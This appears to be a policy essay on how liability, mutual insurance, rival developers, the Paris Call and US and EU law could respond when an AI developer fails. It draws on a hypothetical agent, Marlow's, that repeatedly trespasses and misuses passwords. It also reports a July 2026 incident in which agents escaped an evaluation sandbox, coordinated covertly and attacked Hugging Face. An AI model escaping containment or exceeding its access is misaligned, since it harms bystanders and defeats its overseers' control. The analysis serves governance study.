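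If companies had to share the cost of a disaster, they might at least monitor one another. In a blog post on insurance and liability, Reddy attributes the nuclear industry's peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly to operators' fear of paying for others' negligence. Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), an opinion piece by a member of the institute's advisory board, instead stresses the fear that one firm's bad performance would destroy public confidence in them all. The second explanation fits the dates better, because operators had faced shared payments since the 1975 amendments but founded the institute only after Three Mile Island. AI developers already share a reputation, so making them share costs as well may increase monitoring less than supporters hope.

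### Making rivals cover the shortfall

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, through which American insurance companies help pay the claims owed by an insolvent competitor.

Suppose the developer in the example has four rivals, each able to pay $100 billion. Its own incentive doesn't change, because a disaster costs it $100 billion whether or not the rivals pay. But the precaution now saves each rival $1 billion on average, so the five companies together would save $5 billion by spending $2 billion. They should therefore press the developer to take the precaution, or pay for it between them. However, no rival would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to do so, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The scheme improves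 care only if rivals can see how careful the developer is and can agree on a response.

Friedman expects the developers to agree on safety practices, audits and shared tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. A developer now has little reason to give such tools away, since competitors can copy them without paying. It has more reason if a competitor's disaster will cost it money.

Paying $100 billion each would ruin four rivals that had done nothing wrong. Capping each rival's share could prevent this without removing the incentive. With these numbers, the precaution would still be worth its cost to the group at any cap above $25 billion.

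Friedman would divide the bill according to each company's risk, so that safer companies owe less. The formula might include computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure a company's size, so a large developer that took the $2 billion precaution would get no discount unless the formula also counted something like test results or past incidents.

Friedman thinks an exhaustion condition is the cleanest protection against moral hazard, because the responsible company would lose everything before its rivals paid. But Friedman doubts that it suits AI, since a failing developer might be close to a major safety breakthrough, and its staff and technology could go to less scrupulous owners if it collapsed. Alternatives include a fixed sum, a percentage of what the company can pay, a decision by a public authority, or exhaustion with rare exceptions.

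The exceptions could easily cover every frontier developer, since each does some safety research and could say it was close to a breakthrough. Few officials could prove otherwise during a crisis. A fixed sum is harder to argue about, but it reduces the developer's stake. If the rivals started paying after the first $50 billion and the developer kept the rest of its money, the precaution would save it only $0.5 billion. Friedman would restore some of the incentive through a form of cost recovery, treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay.

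### An insurer owned by the developers

Developers could also pool their money before a disaster through a mutual insurer, which belongs to the companies it insures. Those companies pay the premiums and share any surplus. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose one for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage AI risks, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers rather than an expert investigation of what went wrong.

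A lawsuit over Marlow's forty trespasses might have brought the customer some money without informing anyone else. Engineers from other developers could have asked in April how the agent was getting past the filter, then checked their own agents for the same fault.

The history of fire insurance offers some encouragement. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment. Later, when electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded a laboratory to study them and certify products. According to LawAI, insurers have an economic reason to promote fire safety. Homeowners tend to ignore the protection that a fire-resistant house gives its neighbours, but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains from every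 house that doesn't burn.

Safety research could work the same way. Suppose $3 billion of research would lower each of five developers' chances of causing a disaster by one percentage point. Each would save $1 billion on average, so none would pay for the research alone. Together they would save $5 billion, and a mutual would give them a way to split the cost.

The mutual's premiums would do less to encourage precautions. If it covered $10 billion of each member's losses and priced the risk perfectly, the $2 billion precaution would reduce a member's premium by only $100 million. A mutual of this size would therefore have to influence members mainly through the conditions it set for cover, and a member that disliked them could leave. The conditions would matter much more if the law required developers to have cover before releasing a model.

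Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, and Trout works there. They know the market well but stand to gain from its growth.

### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurers can counter moral hazard by charging risky customers more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, inspecting their work, or refusing cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. The article identifies several conditions that make this more likely:

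- **Companies would otherwise take too little care.** They may be judgment-proof, racing for market share or led by overconfident founders. If they were already careful enough, insurance could only make them less so.
- **The harm is catastrophic and falls on bystanders.** Customers will leave a company whose product keeps failing them, but a stranger whose computer an agent breaks into has no business to withdraw.
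- **One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covers the few major developers.** Competing insurers might underprice the risk or relax their standards to win customers.
- **The law requires cover for catastrophes and bars pure captives.** A captive is an insurer that a company owns to insure itself, so no outsider's money would be at stake.

Trout also favours clear rules that make a particular company liable, in some cases without proof of fault. An insurer would then know whose conduct to watch.

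These conditions come from economic theory and past successes and failures in other industries. Insurers have funded research and enforced safety codes, but some have encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper or hide information. A monopoly insurer wouldn't need to lower its standards to win business, but it would have less reason to improve them, and the companies it was supposed to restrain would own it.

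The same conditions are a reason to question which losses a shared fund should cover. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes mandatory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for rare catastrophes. On Trout's analysis, the pool would cover losses where customers already provide some discipline, and the government would cover those where an insurer's discipline would be most valuable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists a developer mutual, government backstops, and catastrophe bonds among the possible tools for covering catastrophic losses. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Because they provide the money beforehand, nobody has to collect it from rival developers whose shares have just collapsed.

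### The argument over federal support

Trout calls the effect of an expected government bailout or subsidy "charity hazard", which is close to Kornai's soft budget constraint. If the developer in the example thinks the government will save it half the time, the $2 billion precaution is worth $0.5 billion to it instead of $1 billion. The developer also has less reason to buy insurance, which is one argument for making it compulsory.

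A government backstop reduces an AI developer's own loss if it keeps the developer in business, but not if it pays victims after the developer has gone bankrupt. The debate in Washington has mixed these two kinds of support with two others.

| Support | What the government would do | Likely effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Pay victims once the developer's money has run out | Little effect on the developer, though customers may choose less carefully |
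| Bailout | Keep the developer in business | Weaker, because the owners lose less |
| Loan guarantee | Repay lenders if the developer can't | Weaker, because lenders have less reason to watch it |
| Liability waiver | Cancel some of what the developer owes | Weaker, and victims bear the loss |

In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies as it did nuclear plants. For nuclear accidents, private insurers and the operators now pay before the government does. Altman replied, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), that the government is the insurer of last resort for anything "sufficiently huge", as financial crises had shown, and that he expected the same for AI. He said he did not want the government to write OpenAI's insurance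 policies, and he agreed with Cowen that it should not become the insurer of first resort.

On 5 November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal backstop could help finance the company's infrastructure spending. Her suggestion concerned loans rather than disasters. Friar soon said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, as Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he added, according to PC Gamer.

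David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout, and officials said a financial backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* reports that OpenAI continued to lobby for other federal help with AI infrastructure.

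Investors had reason to discount these statements. According to ITPro, OpenAI then had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of 2025. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, told Quartz that OpenAI was making deals with so many partners that they would not want it to fail. As in the flood-plain example, a government can sincerely reject a bailout and then find a year later that it is the cheaper choice.

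Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that Congress should not give AI developers a "blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said holding them responsible was the best safeguard. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that six days later Bessent told CNBC that the government could not take over responsibility from the companies, and that they could slow down whenever they wanted.

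Bessent said the developers were asking for a waiver in return for slowing down. This seems to overstate the request, at least in Anthropic's case. In a plan published days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety while companies worked out voluntary standards. OpenAI had earlier gone further by supporting an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms. Some people in the industry have also asked for a federal liability backstop, according to Hindustan Times.

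Refusing a waiver usefully keeps the developer's own money at risk, but it doesn't settle who would pay the other $900 billion in the example. If the Treasury expects to compensate the victims anyway, it could charge developers for that promise in advance.

### Harm that money can't undo

Compensation, insurance and bonds all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. Common Dreams argues that this assumption fails for catastrophic or existential harm, and that only licensing, independent testing and the power to halt dangerous work would be enough. Weil accepts part of the objection, noting that nobody could sue over human extinction. Money would still help the survivors of a lesser disaster, but not the people it killed.

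One reply is to charge developers for the risk in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure every developer and charge each a fee based on its risk. In the example, if the fee equaled the expected unpaid loss, the $2 billion precaution would lower it from $18 billion to $9 billion, so the developer would willingly take the precaution.

The risk is hard to estimate. Trout would survey experts, including some from the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. This is meant to encourage honesty, but it could fail if the developers' experts coordinated on low estimates. The survey would not need to measure the precaution's effect very precisely. If the estimates reflected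 even an eighth of the improvement, the fee would fall by more than $1 billion, and the developer's own saving would cover the rest of the precaution's cost.

Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government already requires insurers to estimate losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests the same exercise for severe AI risks. However, the fee depends on both the damage from a given attack and its probability, and the probability is harder to agree on.

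Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The court would award damages for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe that the system's deceit showed was possible.

Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are common. If there were 1,000 of them for every disaster costing $1,000 billion, damages of $1 billion each would equal the expected loss. If there were only ten, the damages would have to be $100 billion each, which is everything the developer in the example has. Weil acknowledges that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage, and suggests that governments may need to approve models before release if near misses are rare. A backstop could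 still compensate people for ordinary accidents, but paying a premium should not give a developer permission to create an extinction risk.

### Collusion and hidden incidents

Companies that share losses have good reasons to talk to one another, but some of those conversations could harm customers. Five developers might agree to delay a risky model and charge higher prices in the meantime. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American antitrust law, which can weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption could cover test results and incident reports but exclude prices and customers. Release dates are harder to classify because a delay may be both the safest choice and the most profitable one.

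A mutual could also keep newcomers out. If the law required cover and the only insurer belonged to five established developers, they could refuse a sixth or set standards that only large companies could afford. Bessent warned the House committee about this kind of capture, though he was talking about regulation, not insurance. It would help to give rejected developers a right to appeal to a regulator and to include people from outside the industry on the mutual's board.

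Concealment is probably the more serious problem. Rivals want to find a developer's faults before a disaster because they may have to pay for them, but afterwards they want courts to find that the developer owes as little as possible. They could then all gain from keeping an incident quiet or persuading legislators to narrow the grounds for liability. Friedman concedes that the scheme would be ineffective if courts seldom held developers liable.

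Insurance can also discourage reporting. According to Hindustan Times, Sacks, now on a White House AI task force, suggested that under the September 2026 accord an insurer could sometimes use an internally reported safety problem to deny cover to a company's directors. He meant this to help enforce the accord, but it would also give executives a reason to keep problems out of written reports.

A policy could reverse that incentive by covering incidents a developer reports within a few days and cancelling cover for those it hides. The reports would also have to go to someone outside the mutual, since its members might all prefer to keep incidents quiet. Peer review would need similar protection. The Los Angeles Times piece predicts that few AI companies will lend key employees or risk losing intellectual property, and proposes a permanent, well-paid staff of engineers instead. If such a team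 had learned in March of Marlow's first forty trespasses, it could have checked other companies' agents for the same fault without telling Marlow's rivals how its model worked.

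## Promises of help from rival developers and private bodies

A rival developer could probably repair Marlow's agent better than any public body, because it already employs engineers who train and correct similar models. The best-known promise of help between developers is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, where the company committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project was careful and about to succeed. Marlow would not qualify while its fixes kept failing, and it would have difficulty showing that it was careful when its agent misuses passwords.

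### The charter clause, part by part

The clause concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building such systems would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. It would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone.

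The charter doesn't say who judges whether a project is "value-aligned", so OpenAI decides by default. Companies can easily disagree about this. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for military use, and that OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War. Staff at either company could cite those events as evidence that the other has the wrong values.

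OpenAI explains "comes close" only with an example, that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Suppose that OpenAI and two rivals each have a 70 percent chance of building AGI within two years, but their chances of building it first are 30, 25 and 20 percent. If "success" means building AGI at all, all three meet the example trigger. If it means building AGI first, none of them does. A rival would also have to show OpenAI its unreleased work to prove how close it was, which few companies would do for a competitor that might decide to keep competing.

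OpenAI left the form of assistance to "case-by-case agreements", so it could mean engineers, computing power, money or advice. A surety rescuing a building project must choose from a short list of remedies and act promptly, whereas OpenAI could offer very little and negotiate for as long as it liked. The rival might not want the help, particularly if it brought OpenAI staff into its laboratories.

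The charter also gives the rival no right to enforce the promise, which is a public statement by one company and not an agreement between the two. In the same document, OpenAI commits to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because it thinks policy work alone would not give it enough influence. A company that takes this commitment seriously will usually have a plan for catching up, and so a reason to think that no rival is about to win.

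### The argument that the condition was met

The programmer Simon Willison traced OpenAI's charter to April 2018 and found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. Few people in those years had reason to ask whether a rival was close to AGI. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises a March 2026 blog post which argued that the time had come for OpenAI to stop competing. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was predicting AGI in roughly two years, and public rankings placed OpenAI's main models behind those of Anthropic and Google.

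The argument is strongest where it relies on Altman's own forecast, which OpenAI could hardly dismiss. The rankings are weaker evidence because they compare released models, and a developer that trails by a few points this spring may have something better in training. They also put two rivals ahead, and the charter contains no rule for choosing between them. A ranking of abilities also cannot show that a project is value-aligned.

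Altman's later forecasts make the condition harder to meet. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, OpenAI may reach AGI first and not have to help anyone. The company's optimism about its own progress can therefore keep the promise from ever taking effect, much as Marlow's optimism about its next fix can keep the Standby Office from stepping in.

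The promise has also become far more expensive to keep. OpenAI was a young non-profit research organisation when it made the promise. By April 2026, according to Desmarais, investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped competing now, its shareholders would lose a great deal of money just when the payoff seemed closest.

### Whether the clause still binds OpenAI

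OpenAI's earlier commercial company had a duty to follow the charter. Its operating agreement placed the mission and the charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit, according to *What OpenAI told California’s attorney general*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure without mentioning the clause. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then negotiated twenty concessions before agreeing not to object. One concession required the new company to adopt the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

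Six months after the restructuring, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They did not include the promise to stop and assist, and Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But in September Not For Private Gain found the charter still on OpenAI's website, with that promise intact.

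The best case that OpenAI is still bound starts with the attorneys general, who made their decision not to object to the restructuring depend on the agreed conditions and reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Altman promises in his principles to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he does not announce there that the charter has lapsed. The restructuring also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. OpenAI wrote the charter clause to prevent an unsafe race. If leaving the race counts as a safety question, the directors could not refuse merely because investors would lose money.

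However, the new company's certificate of incorporation does not contain the clause. Not For Private Gain, which argues that the promise should bind the company, concedes that the certificate would have to include the clause for it to be legally binding. A company can adopt a set of principles without being legally obliged to do everything they mention, and a judge would find little to enforce in a promise whose trigger is optional and which doesn't define the help. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision. Altman introduced the 2026 list as the principles that guide OpenAI's work, so a reader could fairly take it as the current list.

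The attorneys general could probably stop OpenAI from quietly deleting the charter, and they might make it explain how it interprets the clause. They seem much less likely to force it to send engineers to Anthropic. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm the commitment and describe how it is preparing to carry it out. A draft agreement or a named person in charge would be better evidence of intent than another statement of principle.

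One sentence in Altman's principles comes closer to a last-resort promise than the charter does, because it ties help to an unsolved problem rather than to a rival's success. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until it has "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems". But he is predicting what OpenAI will need, and the other developers have not promised to provide it.

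### Alerts under the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with executives from ten companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face among the companies.

The signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers of advanced models also promised to build mechanisms for interrupting the models and to let qualified outsiders evaluate them. President Emmanuel Macron, who convened the meeting, spoke of "better sharing of alerts in the event of a serious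 incident", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

The declaration, as quoted in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, mentions the need "to formulate collective responses to emerging threats", which might suggest more than an alert. However, ABC Color reports that the signatories agreed only to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

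Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's contents but told Global News that such statements never work without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). His concern applies especially to alerts, because the company that has to send one may be embarrassed by it.

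The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives some idea of what alerts could achieve, since both companies later signed the Call. Not For Private Gain has assembled the dates from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. The agents began exchanging messages on an improvised message board on 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

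A promise to report serious incidents would probably not have produced a warning in June, because OpenAI's staff did not think the activity was serious enough to stop the test. An alert from the victim, Hugging Face, could have done more. If Hugging Face had spotted the intrusion in progress and had a direct way to contact every large developer, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents and switched them off. Somebody at OpenAI would still have had to check its logs promptly.

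If Marlow had signed the Call, it would have promised to warn others about its agent and to build a way to switch it off. But the hospitals would still have had no replacement, because the Call does not require anyone to provide one. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might be the most useful part for Marlow's customers. An engineer who knew that the third fix had failed could report it even if Marlow's managers preferred to wait for the fourth.

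### Contingency plans and a shared framework

In October 2026 Axios reported that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately considering what would happen after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months, according to the reprint in Ya Libnan, *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026).

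The reported plans were mostly political. Executives expected a public revolt and wanted to shape the resulting laws, so the work focused mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for different circumstances and do not treat them as inevitable. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* also includes this statement. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither article describes a joint plan or an agreement to lend staff. The companies may well have technical plans that they did not discuss with reporters, but a hospital can't rely on those plans without knowing about them.

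Developers have cooperated more directly on prevention. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, but he gave no details, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Lawyers had warned that coordination among the largest developers might count as an illegal restriction of output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to consider an exemption for safety work, while Lehane thought none was necessary.

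Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called Amodei's request a red flag. He feared that a few companies in Silicon Valley would set the standard and "pull up the ladder behind them", CityNews reports in *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). This is a stronger objection to a joint slowdown than to a rescue, because lending engineers to Marlow for three months would not reduce what anyone sells. But if the three largest developers promised to help only one another, they could shut out newcomers, as a mutual insurer could.

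### Foundations and evaluators

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, has more money than any other private body likely to take an interest. Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion. In March 2026 the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and the areas it has chosen to fund include AI resilience. But it makes grants at its own discretion and would have no obligation to pay if a developer failed. Most of its wealth is also in OpenAI shares, so if OpenAI caused a disaster, the foundation would have less to give just when its help was most needed.

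The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and that the company had not resisted. The committee can therefore intervene before a developer has run out of remedies. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of dedicated staff to support them, so they could stop a release but might be unable to repair the model.

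On 26 August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Such an investigation could help a rescuer decide where to start, but conducting it did not commit either group to investigating the next incident.

LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, might eventually provide a replacement model. CityNews reports that Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for its work on AI "designed to be trustworthy and safe from inception". Such a model could suit hospitals whose main system had failed, but the money is for developing it, not for keeping a service on standby.

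None of these arrangements promises help to a developer whose own fixes have failed.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Help owed | Who can demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | A careful rival comes close to AGI | Assistance of an unspecified kind, and an end to competition | No rival; the attorneys general might press OpenAI |
| Altman's 2026 principles | OpenAI faces serious unsolved problems | None; OpenAI expects to collaborate | Nobody |
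| Paris Call | A serious incident | A warning | Nobody |
| Developers' contingency exercises | A catastrophe | None announced | Nobody |
| Framework among three developers | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants | None | Whatever it chooses to fund | Nobody |
| METR and Redwood's investigation | The July attack | None promised; they published their findings | Nobody |

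### What a rival would want in return

The earlier game may explain why rivals have not offered more. Rivals may find a rescue worth funding together even if none would pay for it alone, as with shared safety research. Some might also gain from Marlow's collapse.

Suppose that the collapse would cost one rival $10 million, because customers would lose trust in AI agents generally, but would also bring it customers worth $15 million. That rival would gain $5 million from the failure, so it will help only for a fee of at least $35 million, which covers the $30 million cost of the rescue and the $5 million gain it would give up. Marlow would lose $30 million from an unresolved failure and will not pay more than that. The two companies therefore can't agree on a fee by themselves, even though a rescue would save the public $100 million. The hospitals, or a public body acting for them, would have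 to add the missing $5 million.

Rivals sometimes help without a contract. Exxon and Shell assisted BP in 2010, perhaps because a longer spill threatened offshore drilling for all of them. AI developers might also help a rival after a disaster that frightened everyone. They have less reason to help with forty small trespasses at a company whose customers they want.

A mutual insurer could make help a condition of membership, or one company could secure help from another by paying a retainer. Marlow might pay a named rival each year to keep ten engineers familiar with its system, and deposit the full fee for a rescue in advance. Because this would show a competitor how its product works, Marlow might insist that those engineers not work on competing products for a year.

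Marlow would also fear losing its hospital customers to the rescuer as soon as it asked for help. Rivals could not safely promise not to take them, because American antitrust law generally treats agreements between competitors to divide customers as illegal, whatever the motive. The hospitals could instead commit by contract to stay with Marlow for three months after it reported a failure, provided that it reported within days and somebody kept their deliveries moving in the meantime.

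## Government powers to step in when an AI developer fails

In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced three bills on the most powerful AI models. Two of them would let the government order a developer to stop. Marlow could refuse help from a rival or a foundation, but it would have to obey such an order.

Laws and bills on such orders differ on what triggers action, whether the developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, who decides, and how long an order lasts. They differ less than one might expect on whether the government is required to act or only allowed to.

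### The breach and the bills that followed

The breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation that prompts models to find and exploit security flaws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards, and that one of the two models involved was an advanced internal prototype. The agents escaped their isolated environment partly through a previously unknown flaw in internal software, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal, another technology firm.

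A government order would have had little chance of preventing this attack, because the attack lasted less than a week and the earlier warning signs were visible only inside OpenAI. At most, an order could have kept OpenAI from running similar tests afterwards until it had fixed its test isolation.

The breach probably did more to speed up American legislation than to shape it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, grew out of a discussion draft published on 4 June. The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the copy on its sponsor's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the attack. Later proposals responded more directly to the breach. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two House members cited the incident in September when they announced a bill on tracking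 and controlling AI agents.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union already had a law that might cover such cases. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones on models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the Union. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack ended. Under articles 91 to 94, a case can go through these steps:

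1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If the answers don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model under article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Before demanding access or requesting changes, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards.
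4. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue on changes, article 93 lets the Commission make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.
5. The Commission may instead request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Act has no strict exhaustion condition, because the Commission can restrict a model without first opening a dialogue with the developer. The Commission must generally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. In a dialogue, a cooperative developer can propose its own remedy, and the Commission can refuse a weak one.

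Binding commitments help with the problem of endless new fixes if they specify results. Suppose Marlow commits to retraining its agent within six weeks. It could keep that commitment while the agent went on misusing passwords, and the Commission would have declared the matter closed. If Marlow instead commits to a maximum number of unauthorised actions, a failed repair also breaches the commitment.

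A developer that ignores a request under article 93 can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI expected to reach revenue of about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, which would make its maximum fine around $600 million. That is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, and it would probably worry more about losing the European market.

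The Commission has moved slowly. KultureGeek reports that it sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. An investigation that starts five or six months after a breach can punish a failure and improve later tests, but it can't serve as an emergency response.

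The companies may also dispute whether the law applies, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

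This reading makes practical sense, because an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is no less harmful to that person if it started in a laboratory. But the exemption depends on when a developer puts its model on the market, and an escaped prototype isn't on the market. The Commission may have a stronger case under article 55, which requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing it. That case would be easier to make about a model already on the market than about the unreleased prototype.

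### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American procedure is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 23 July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers internal use, the Secretary could apply it to a model that a company was still testing.

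The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as the model helping somebody build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. No one has to show that the developer tried and failed to repair the model.

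Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and "an opportunity to cure and to be heard". If the risk is too imminent for that, the order takes effect at once and the developer gets the opportunity afterward. The bill doesn't set a length for this opportunity, so it isn't a cure period in the strict sense. The Secretary could allow only three days, or could grant another week each time the developer offers a new plan. The bill also specifies that an order doesn't require an available remedy, so the Secretary can act even when nobody knows how to fix the model.

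A provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. If both use all their time, the ruling comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary could not impose a second provisional order without materially different facts. A final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

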